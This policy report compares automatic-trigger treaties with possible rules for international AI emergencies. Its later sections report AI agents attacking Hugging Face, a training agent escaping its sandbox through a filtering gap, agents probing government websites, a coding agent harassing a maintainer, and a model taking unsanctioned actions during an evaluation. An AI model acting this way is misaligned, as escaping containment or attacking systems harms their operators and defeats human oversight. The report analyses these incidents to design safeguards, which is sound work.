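The IEA lists six joint actions in *Oil security and emergency response*, none of which was oil sharing. They include the 1991 action and later releases in 2005, when hurricanes damaged American oil facilities, in 2011, during the Libyan civil war, and twice in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Members contribute in proportion to their oil consumption, so they do not have to negotiate their shares each time.

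The sixth action followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East on 28 February 2026. Oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz fell to less than a tenth of their earlier level, according to the IEA (2026). The 32 members met on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day to release 400 million barrels, the largest amount ever. This took 11 days from the start of the war, less than half the treaty's worst case.

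The 7% trigger had probably been met, but members still preferred a release. The IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) describes a bigger supply loss than in 1973, with flows through the strait falling from about 20 million barrels a day to almost nothing. The world uses a little over 100 million barrels a day, so the loss looks well above 7% even after allowing for pipelines that avoid the strait.

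Delivery was much slower than the decision. Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026) reports that members had released about 330 million barrels by mid-October. That averages about 1.5 million a day since March. The Governing Board then agreed to speed up the rest.

Preparation therefore proved more useful than automatic activation. Members used the stocks, the data system and the burden-sharing formula. They decided quickly because they are all oil consumers with similar interests. The automatic rule would have mattered more if they had disagreed, but there is no recorded case to test this.

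### Restoring sanctions on Iran

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council endorsed the deal and lifted the sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments feared that if Iran broke its promises, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back, so the Council added a mechanism known as "snapback".

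A state party to the deal starts the mechanism by notifying the Council of what the state believes is "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution by the deadline, the old sanctions return.

This reverses the usual effect of the veto. Normally a permanent member can veto sanctions. Here the vote is on whether to continue the relief, so a permanent member can bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. Continuing the relief requires nine votes and the agreement of every permanent member. As in the oil treaty, a vote is needed to stop the action rather than to start it. But a single state can start snapback on its own judgement, with no neutral staff to check the facts and no measurable threshold.

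The first attempt to use snapback failed because of a dispute over who could trigger it. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to start snapback in August 2020. In a legal argument that the United Nations (2020) circulated, it claimed that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and that leaving the deal could not change this. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action. The United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other country applied them. The resolution named the participants but did not specify what would happen if one left.

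France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, started snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had long exceeded the agreed limits on enriching uranium, and the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October. The three governments offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to talks with the United States, but they and Iran did not reach an agreement.

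On 19 September the Council voted on continuing the relief, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. The resolution fell five votes short, so nobody had to use the reversed veto. The rule was still decisive, because under normal procedure the nine opponents would have had just enough votes to restore the sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed the decision. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also failed. The United Nations dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September, while the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* gives 28 September. The dates differ because the deadline was midnight Greenwich Mean Time, when it was still the evening of the 27th in New York.

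The 30 days do not include the time a government spends deciding whether to start the clock. The three European states had begun the deal's own dispute procedure in January 2020, more than five years earlier (United Nations, 2025). Iran had warned that it would treat restored sanctions as a reason to stop keeping its side of the deal. The trigger could be used only once, and using it was likely to destroy what remained of the agreement, so the Europeans had good reason to keep it as a threat for as long as they could.

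Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions returned. They argue that the three states had broken their own promises and had not properly completed the dispute procedure, so their notice had no legal effect. Russia adds that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the matter ended with it. The three states answer that they used the procedure in 2020 and that the sanctions came back before the expiry date.

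The dispute matters because UN sanctions work only if each country enforces them, and China is Iran's main oil customer. Enforcement also relies on a committee of the Council and a panel of experts who look for violations, and decisions about both are subject to the usual veto. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that Western states tried to get the committee working again in September 2026, after the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Council, but Russia and China objected. A week later the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate. The proposal had received eleven votes, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

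The drafters removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but not from the later decisions needed to monitor them. The mechanism restored the legal obligation on time but could not make two powerful opponents comply.

### Boarding suspicious ships

A navy normally needs permission from a ship's flag state, the country where the ship is registered, before boarding it on the high seas. Many merchant ships fly the flags of countries such as Panama and Liberia, whose governments have little to do with the owners or the cargo. While the navy waits for an answer, a suspicious ship may reach port or its crew may throw evidence overboard.

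In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to intercept shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. It then negotiated boarding agreements with flag states, starting with Liberia in February 2004 and Panama that May. Later agreements included the US State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* and a similar one with Belize.

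A boarding begins with a request to the flag state that identifies the ship and explains why the navy suspects it. The flag state can confirm that the ship is on its register and allow the boarding, or it can refuse. The company that runs Liberia's ship registry answers as the government's agent, according to MarineLink, a shipping news site, so the request does not have to wait for a minister. The Arms Control Association reports that the Liberian and Panamanian agreements treat two hours without an answer as consent. Not all the later agreements do this.

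This is deemed consent with a far shorter deadline than the ten months most states had to reject the amended health regulations. Like NATO's silence procedure, it limits delay but doesn't resolve disagreement, because the flag state can still refuse. It also guards against practical problems, such as an official who is asleep or cannot be found. The agreements apply in both directions, so Liberia could ask to board an American ship, although in practice the United States has the warships.

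Governments have disclosed very little about how often they use the agreements. The clearest reported case involved the *Light*, a cargo ship registered in Belize. In May 2011, the United States suspected it of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar, and Belize gave permission to board. The captain refused to let the Americans on. The US destroyer did not force a boarding, but followed the ship until it turned back to North Korea. Because Belize had answered, the United States did not need to treat silence as permission, and it is unclear whether Washington formally invoked the agreement.

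No boarding based on deemed consent is publicly known. The secrecy of such operations also makes the wider initiative hard to judge, a problem that early critics raised, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). A two-hour limit may still have an effect even if it never expires, because it gives the registry a reason to answer quickly. The US Coast Guard regularly uses the older agreements against drug smuggling on which the United States modelled these, so they offer better evidence that advance permission can work at sea.

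### The rules compared

| Agreement | Who pulls the trigger | What happens by default | Who can stop it | How long it takes | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil sharing | IEA Secretariat, after finding a loss of 7% | Members cut consumption and share oil | A special majority of governments | Up to about 24 days | Members have never activated it |
| Oil stock releases | IEA governments together | Nothing | Governments that do not agree | 11 days in 2026, from the start of the war to the decision | Six joint actions since 1991 |
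| Iran snapback | Any state still in the nuclear deal | UN sanctions return | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes the relief | 30 days | Sanctions returned, but Russia and China reject them |
| Ship boarding (Liberia and Panama) | The state that suspects a ship | It may board | The flag state, by refusing in time | Two hours | No publicly known use of the silence rule |

The table includes stock releases for contrast because they have no automatic trigger. They are also the only arrangement in the table that states have used repeatedly.

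### Why states accepted automatic action

Each agreement covers a narrow subject, and the parties knew in advance what they were accepting. Liberia gave the US Navy a quick procedure for searching its ships for one kind of cargo, not a general right to search them. Snapback restored sanctions that the Council had already written against one country, and the mechanism had an expiry date. Resolution 2231 also protected business contracts signed before the sanctions returned, if they complied with the deal. This limited what Russian and Chinese companies could lose, and probably made it easier for their governments to vote for the resolution in 2015.

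A measurable trigger gives governments some protection from political pressure and false alarms. The oil treaty went furthest in this direction, with a numerical threshold, a data system and a neutral body to decide whether the threshold had been met. But a measurable trigger can also miss the harm. The oil system stayed inactive while prices doubled, because governments had based the threshold on a quantity they could measure and the damage came from something else.

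Snapback shows that states may accept a trigger without a numerical threshold. They trusted a short list of governments to judge Iran's conduct and relied on the political consequences of using the mechanism to deter frivolous notices. Such a trigger can cover violations that nobody foresaw, but it also makes it easier for opponents to argue that it was never properly invoked, as most of the Council did in 2020 and Russia and China did in 2025. A numerical threshold would have left them less room for legal argument, though it would not have ended the political disagreement.

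States also find it easier to accept action that they can undo. If a navy searches a ship and finds nothing, the ship can continue after a few hours' delay. If the search finds weapons, the flag state can still claim jurisdiction. Oil sharing ends much as it starts. Once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, the measures stop unless a special majority votes to keep them. The supplier loses some fuel, but the receiving country pays for it.

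Snapback is much harder to reverse. To lift the sanctions, the Council would have to adopt a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. Russia and China accepted this in 2015, perhaps because Iran was keeping to the deal and a violation seemed unlikely. The difficulty of reversing snapback may also help explain why the European governments waited so long to trigger it.

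Automatic rules work best when the party that wants the action can carry it out itself. After two hours of silence from Liberia, the US Navy can board a Liberian ship without its help. Sanctions depend on enforcement by nearly two hundred countries, including some that oppose them. Oil sharing falls between the two. Each member would have to order its own companies to give up oil, but it could expect help when its own supply failed. A rule requiring the shutdown of computers abroad would resemble sanctions more than a boarding, because the host state would normally have to act.

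## What could serve as the trigger in an AI emergency?

A measured loss of supply could trigger the oil treaty, and a government's belief that Iran had broken its promises could trigger snapback. Drafters of an AI agreement would have to choose their own trigger. The five main candidates are harm already done, a dangerous capability, stolen model weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and a suspicion that AI is behind an unexplained disaster. Some of these would apply much earlier than others, and some would be visible only to the developer.

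### Five candidates

Harm is the easiest trigger to prove. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* defines an AI catastrophe as an event likely to kill at least dozens of people or cause at least billions of dollars in damage, a threshold consistent with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Governments could hardly dispute that dozens of people had died, though they might well dispute that an AI system was responsible. But a system that can copy itself may have spread too far to be shut down by the time the deaths are confirmed.

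A capability trigger would apply once tests showed that a model could do something dangerous, whether or not it had done it. Developers already use such thresholds internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. Even with full access to the model, the developer could not yet tell whether it had reached that level. By mid-September Astra models were on the market. A model also keeps its capabilities, so this trigger would apply for as long as the model existed. It is better suited to decisions about training and release than to emergencies.

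Computing power is easier to measure than capability. *Summary* (2026), which outlines a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets the threshold for a cluster of chips at the computing power of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Inspectors can count chips, but they learn little from the count about what a model is doing on them. Thresholds also go out of date as training methods improve. The treaty would therefore let the head of its technical body change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency. The oil-importing countries had no such option in 1979, when their trigger turned out to measure the wrong thing.

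The theft of a model's weights could serve as a trigger because it is a single event that usually comes before any harm. A thief can run the stolen copy anywhere and the developer cannot recall it, so other governments would want to know quickly. But the developer may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. And if a government in the agreement was behind the theft, it would learn from the notice sent to all parties that the developer had found out.

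Loss of control is the trigger closest to the danger that a coordinated shutdown is meant to address, but it is hard to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees, based on how severe and how persistent the event is. The lowest is a "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience, followed by "bounded" and then "strict" loss of control. An agreement could require its parties to give notice of a deviation and to act jointly in response to bounded loss of control. Joint action should not wait for strict loss of control, because people may be unable to regain control by then.

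### Acting on suspicion

Jon Truby, the legal scholar who wants a UN-backed framework, thinks governments should be able to act before they know that AI is the cause. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, he expects the first signs to look like an ordinary outage or security failure, with card payments failing and ambulances going to the wrong address. Investigators might not discover until later, if ever, that an AI system had played a part. If the rules required proof, governments would spend the first hours arguing about forensics.

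Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that risks severe harm across borders and that no single country can handle alone. The definition includes events in which AI is only a suspected cause, or one of several plausible causes. Governments would agree in advance on what makes a suspicion credible and list the possible measures, such as slowing down high-risk AI services or switching critical infrastructure to manual control.

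This argument is persuasive for measures that make sense whatever the cause, such as running a water plant by hand, which protects it from a human hacker as well as from a rogue AI. It is less persuasive for a shutdown abroad. If the American power grid failed and Washington asked Beijing to halt a data centre on suspicion alone, Beijing would probably take the request as an accusation. A government could also invent a suspicion to interrupt a rival's research. Truby's severity conditions would exclude minor outages, but they would not stop a false claim made during a real disaster. One answer is to let suspicion trigger only mild duties, such as answering questions and preserving computer logs, and to require better evidence for anything more.

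### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues have tried to write such rules down and test them. They started with 27 considerations from AI law and from fields such as health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight criteria that an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause? The assessor records how confident the answer is.
2. Is the incident in scope? The framework has no exclusions of its own but accepts those in existing law, such as exclusions for military systems.
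3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and does it reach one of the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
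7. Would irreversible damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

There are three possible results. "Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means that governments should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An incident that meets the third criterion escalates at once, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Other incidents escalate if they involve severe harm and need cross-border containment. A near miss leads to an alert.

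The third criterion is a pre-harm trigger, modelled on the short list of diseases that countries must report from the first case. Gomez and colleagues think such triggers are justified when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and the harm it leads to.

The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents:

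| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news articles written with AI | Escalate |
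| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
| Researchers entered an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed role for AI | Discard |
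| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two warranted an alert and three were irrelevant. The coding agent was the only loss-of-control case. It led only to an alert, although the third criterion lists loss of developer control as a reason to escalate immediately, and the paper does not explain why. The agent did little damage, and nobody had identified its operator or the model it ran on, so there was no known developer to ask about control. An alert seems a sensible response to an agent that harassed one person, but with no other loss-of-control case, the exercise never tested that trigger on an incident serious enough for a shutdown.

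Some of the escalations also relied on judgement. The Grok images and the psychological harm escalated only because the assessors considered the total of many small harms, as neither case reached the fourth level of severity in any single category. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they were testing a framework they had designed themselves. For most of the five, international coordination would also mean measures such as joint investigations or common rules for chatbots rather than a shutdown, so a shutdown would need a narrower trigger.

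### Laws that mostly wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with two laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that both mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act recognises four kinds of serious incident, concerning health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, and property or the environment. All four presuppose harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. But to use that exception, a developer would have to work out during an emergency which of the many EU laws on rights a model had infringed.

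California's SB 53 defines the largest disasters as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. According to Gomez and colleagues, only one clause applies without confirmed harm, and it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

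The thresholds in SB 53 are clear, but they exclude moderately severe incidents, such as a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people. The EU's rules for financial companies use several lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. An AI agreement could also use several thresholds, with a low one for notification and a much higher one for a shutdown.

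California concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although Transformer, a publication about AI policy, called it a textbook case of loss of control. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request could help repair OpenAI's reputation, and stricter rules would also bind its competitors.

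### Who would notice

Unlike a radioactive release, a failure inside an AI company may leave no outside sign. A model that misbehaves during training uses the same chips and electricity as one that behaves well. Gomez and colleagues base an argument for compulsory reporting on what they call "detection asymmetry": developers see almost all of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it, while the people who could judge the harm never see the event that led to it.

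Compulsory reporting works only if the developer knows what has happened. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Fortune, however, reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the complaint presents only one side of a lawsuit. But if OpenAI's account is right, a duty to report a known loss of control would have begun only after the victim had told OpenAI. A victim's report should therefore also be able to trigger the procedure.

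Outside evaluators are another source of evidence. In September 2026 the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a website of the US Department of Education. OpenAI had not confirmed this, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Governments can also run tests themselves. OpenAI has disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.6 Sol taking two unsanctioned actions during a cybersecurity evaluation, so a foreign government learned directly how an American model behaved. But evaluators see only the models that developers give them, or activity that has already reached the public internet, so they may miss an unreleased model in a company's own data centre.

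Employees can see more than outsiders. According to The Progressive (2026), SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both protect whistleblowers but were designed for routine oversight, not for a crisis. An employee who suspects a dangerous failure needs to know whom to call that night, and needs protection even if the suspicion is wrong. An international agreement could let employees report directly to an international body, just as the World Health Organization accepts unofficial reports of disease. Governments would probably resist this for employees working on military systems.

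Regulators can ask questions afterwards, but this is slow. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on 2 October that California opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and later served a subpoena for more details about the security of its models. California is the company's home state and still needed a subpoena, so a foreign government with no authority over the company can expect to learn even less.

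Some incidents leave no trace in any developer's systems. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) cites state influence campaigns that only intelligence services and investigative journalists had uncovered. An agreement that accepted reports only from developers would miss such incidents.

### How many alarms would be real

The more people can raise an alarm, the more false alarms there will be. Suppose that one report in every 1,000 concerns a truly dangerous case. Officials screen the reports with a test that catches 95% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The test seems accurate, but consider what happens with 100,000 reports:

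| | Reports | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

share of alarms that are real = 95 / 2,093 = about 4.5%

More than 95% of the alarms would be false because harmless reports are so much more common than dangerous ones. Officials would respond about 22 times for every real case and would still miss five of the 100 dangerous cases.

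These figures are invented because nobody knows the true rates for AI, and the result depends heavily on them. If one report in 100 involved a real danger, about 32% of the alarms would be real. But serious emergencies are probably rare compared with the strange behaviour that developers see in testing, so the share of real alarms is likely to be low unless the trigger is very narrow.

The calculation helps decide how strong the first response should be. If officials respond to every alarm in the same way, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a real case is more than 22 times its cost. If disconnecting a suspicious system for a few hours costs $1 million, it must prevent more than $22 million of harm in each real case, which is a low bar for an AI emergency. If halting several data centres for a week costs $1 billion, it must prevent more than $22 billion. Frequent halts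 on that scale would also make governments ignore the alarm or leave the agreement.

A short, reversible first step gives officials time for a second check. If this check is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 90 dangerous cases and 40 harmless ones remain, and the share that are dangerous rises from 4.5% to about 69%. A longer shutdown is then much easier to justify. In practice, the second check would be less independent because both checks would rely partly on the same developer's data. The second check would also miss about five more dangerous cases, so officials should keep watching the systems they have cleared.

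The first step can be fast. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But a brief disconnection works only if officials know where the AI is running, and it does not stop copies that have already escaped. Even a few hours offline may also cause irreversible harm at a hospital that depends on the same machines.

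### The September pause

OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026 is a test of these triggers. On 20 September an agent was doing a search task during training. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

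The company stopped the affected training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Condon reports that the company decided to halt development hours after a separate disclosure, on Friday 25 September, that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

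No international agreement required the United States to notify anyone. The candidate triggers would have given different results:

| Rule | Did the escape meet it? | Notice to other states? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage | No known harm of this kind | No |
| SB 53's clause on deception | Unclear, since the agent evaded a control but may not have deceived anyone | No, at most a report to California |
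| Capability threshold | Not known for this research model | Only if the agreement required notice of test results |
| Theft of weights | No reported theft | No |
| Loss of developer control, as in Gomez and colleagues | Yes, on a literal reading | Yes, immediately |
| Near miss, as in Gomez and colleagues | Probably | Yes, as an alert |
| Truby's definition of an emergency | Probably not, since one company could handle it | No |

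Only the triggers for loss of control and near misses would clearly have led to a notice, and the first depends on its wording. The escape qualifies if any action outside the developer's control counts, but probably not if the developer must also be unable to regain control readily. OpenAI did stop the run, though TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a kill switch failed. Drafters could reduce the uncertainty with a time limit, for example by requiring notice whenever a developer cannot confirm within an hour that it has stopped every copy.

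Grouping related incidents might have strengthened the case. The July attack, the summer's incidents on government websites and the September escape all involved OpenAI's agents doing things online that nobody had asked them to do. In September the company also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. An assessor who found a common cause could have treated the incidents as a pattern, though one with little known physical harm.

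An alert would have been the proportionate response. Under a 24-hour deadline, other governments would have heard of the escape by 21 September, several days before the press reported the pause. They would have had no reason to shut anything down, but they could have asked their own developers to check for the same gap in their filters.

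## What have governments and researchers agreed or proposed for AI emergencies?

By early December 2026, no agreement that included the United States or China required a government to warn others about a dangerous AI system or shut one down. Governments had issued two nonbinding joint declarations that autumn. The United States and China had agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents to each other, but had published no rules for using it.

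### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable AI models. The signatories ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

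The last phrase contains a trigger and a procedure, but the leaders asked states only to explore the idea. They did not set a threshold or say who would decide whether a model had crossed it. The institution could call a meeting, as a NATO member can under Article 4, but the participants would have no duty to act.

Like any capability trigger, this one suits decisions about release better than emergencies. Elsewhere in the text, the leaders ask governments and regional organisations for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents", which is more relevant to a model that escapes later. This would be a form of notification, but the leaders did not define a serious incident or say who should receive the reports. Neither the text nor the nuclear notification convention sets a deadline in hours, but the convention specifies what a state must report and to whom.

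### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed a longer text in Paris. Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Five of the nine governments had also joined the September call.

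| Text | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris Declaration only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

The United States and China signed neither text, but three of the largest American AI companies signed the one in Paris. The companies' signatures have some value because a developer can switch off its own machines without a diplomatic agreement.

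In the declaration's firmest promise, developers of frontier models "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise extends to training and internal use, so it would cover a research model like the one that reached the internet in September. But the words "within their control" exclude a stolen copy, or one that has moved itself to a rented server. They also exclude copies of the open-weight models that companies such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish for anyone to download and run. The declaration does not specify when a company must use its mechanism, or whether a government can order it to.

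The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential to prevent cascading systemic risks" and want to build them on existing arrangements, including those for cyberattacks. This is a sensible starting point because national cybersecurity agencies already exchange urgent warnings. On classification, they only "recognize the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements to align on incident classification", which commits nobody to a common scale. Without one, two governments could read the same report and disagree about whether it describes an emergency. The European officials who rehearsed an AI crisis lost time to this kind of disagreement even within a single government.

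The declaration's signatories want to share information about "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as harm that has already occurred. These signals could include a near miss or a worrying test result. The signatories have not decided whether an organisation needs to run this exchange, and have agreed only on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Governments also promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. The channels would be national, and the declaration does not require a government that receives a warning to share it with other countries.

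### The line between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI incidents in spring 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) identifies this announcement as the turning point for reviving official talks. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

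Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the proposal left out American controls on chip exports, and Beijing had not replied by 21 September. On 24 September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had confirmed that the two sides held a first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks.

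The US and Chinese governments announced an agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements. The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI", and the state news agency, Xinhua, confirmed the agreement in *Urgent* (2026).

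China has therefore agreed to create the line. The White House issued its statement late on a Friday night, which caused some confusion. Earlier that day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent's own remarks added to the confusion. On 3 October, The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reported that Bessent was proposing a notification process on the assumption that Beijing would agree, although Beijing had announced its agreement a week earlier. The two governments may have agreed to have a line but not on how to use it, or the newspaper may have been describing the September proposal without the later news. Bessent was unambiguous in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying the two sides had agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each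 other to serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi wanted closer coordination on AI security risks and Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. The report does not mention the channel.

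Neither government has published the details that would make the line useful. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) still found no public information on who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

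The hotline agreement that Moscow and Washington signed in June 1963 was much more detailed. Its annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The line was working 71 days after signature. On 5 December 2026, 70 days after China confirmed the AI channel, neither party to it had announced that it was in operation. Agreeing on what to report is probably harder for the two sides than setting up the technology, and they may have reasons to leave the reporting terms vague.

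A working line also helps only if the other side is willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Both governments seem aware of the problem, and at the September summit they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

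Experts disagree about how much more the two governments should attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings at which technical specialists compare methods for testing models and reducing risks. The two sides would not bargain or make their safety measures depend on each other's, though each might promise to contact the other about urgent events. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis-management mechanism, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious until the two countries trust each other more.

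Experience gives their caution some support. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. But if the hotline has no agreed red lines, an official with many reasons to wait will have to decide during an incident whether it is serious enough to report to a rival.

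### The United Nations and China's domestic plans

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a broader agreement. On 23 November, he gave countries a year as the target for developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). States concluded the nuclear accident conventions in five months, but they had just been through Chernobyl and had IAEA guidelines to work from. Guterres has no comparable draft that governments have already discussed. The United States also opposes global regulation of AI, as Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

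China has meanwhile been preparing for AI emergencies at home. Its emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The national plan of February 2025 brought AI security incidents into this system, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* found that the authorities were still working out what prevention and warning should involve for AI. The paper proposes borrowing from the safety policies of AI developers abroad, so that companies would test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them and decide in advance what to do if they found any.

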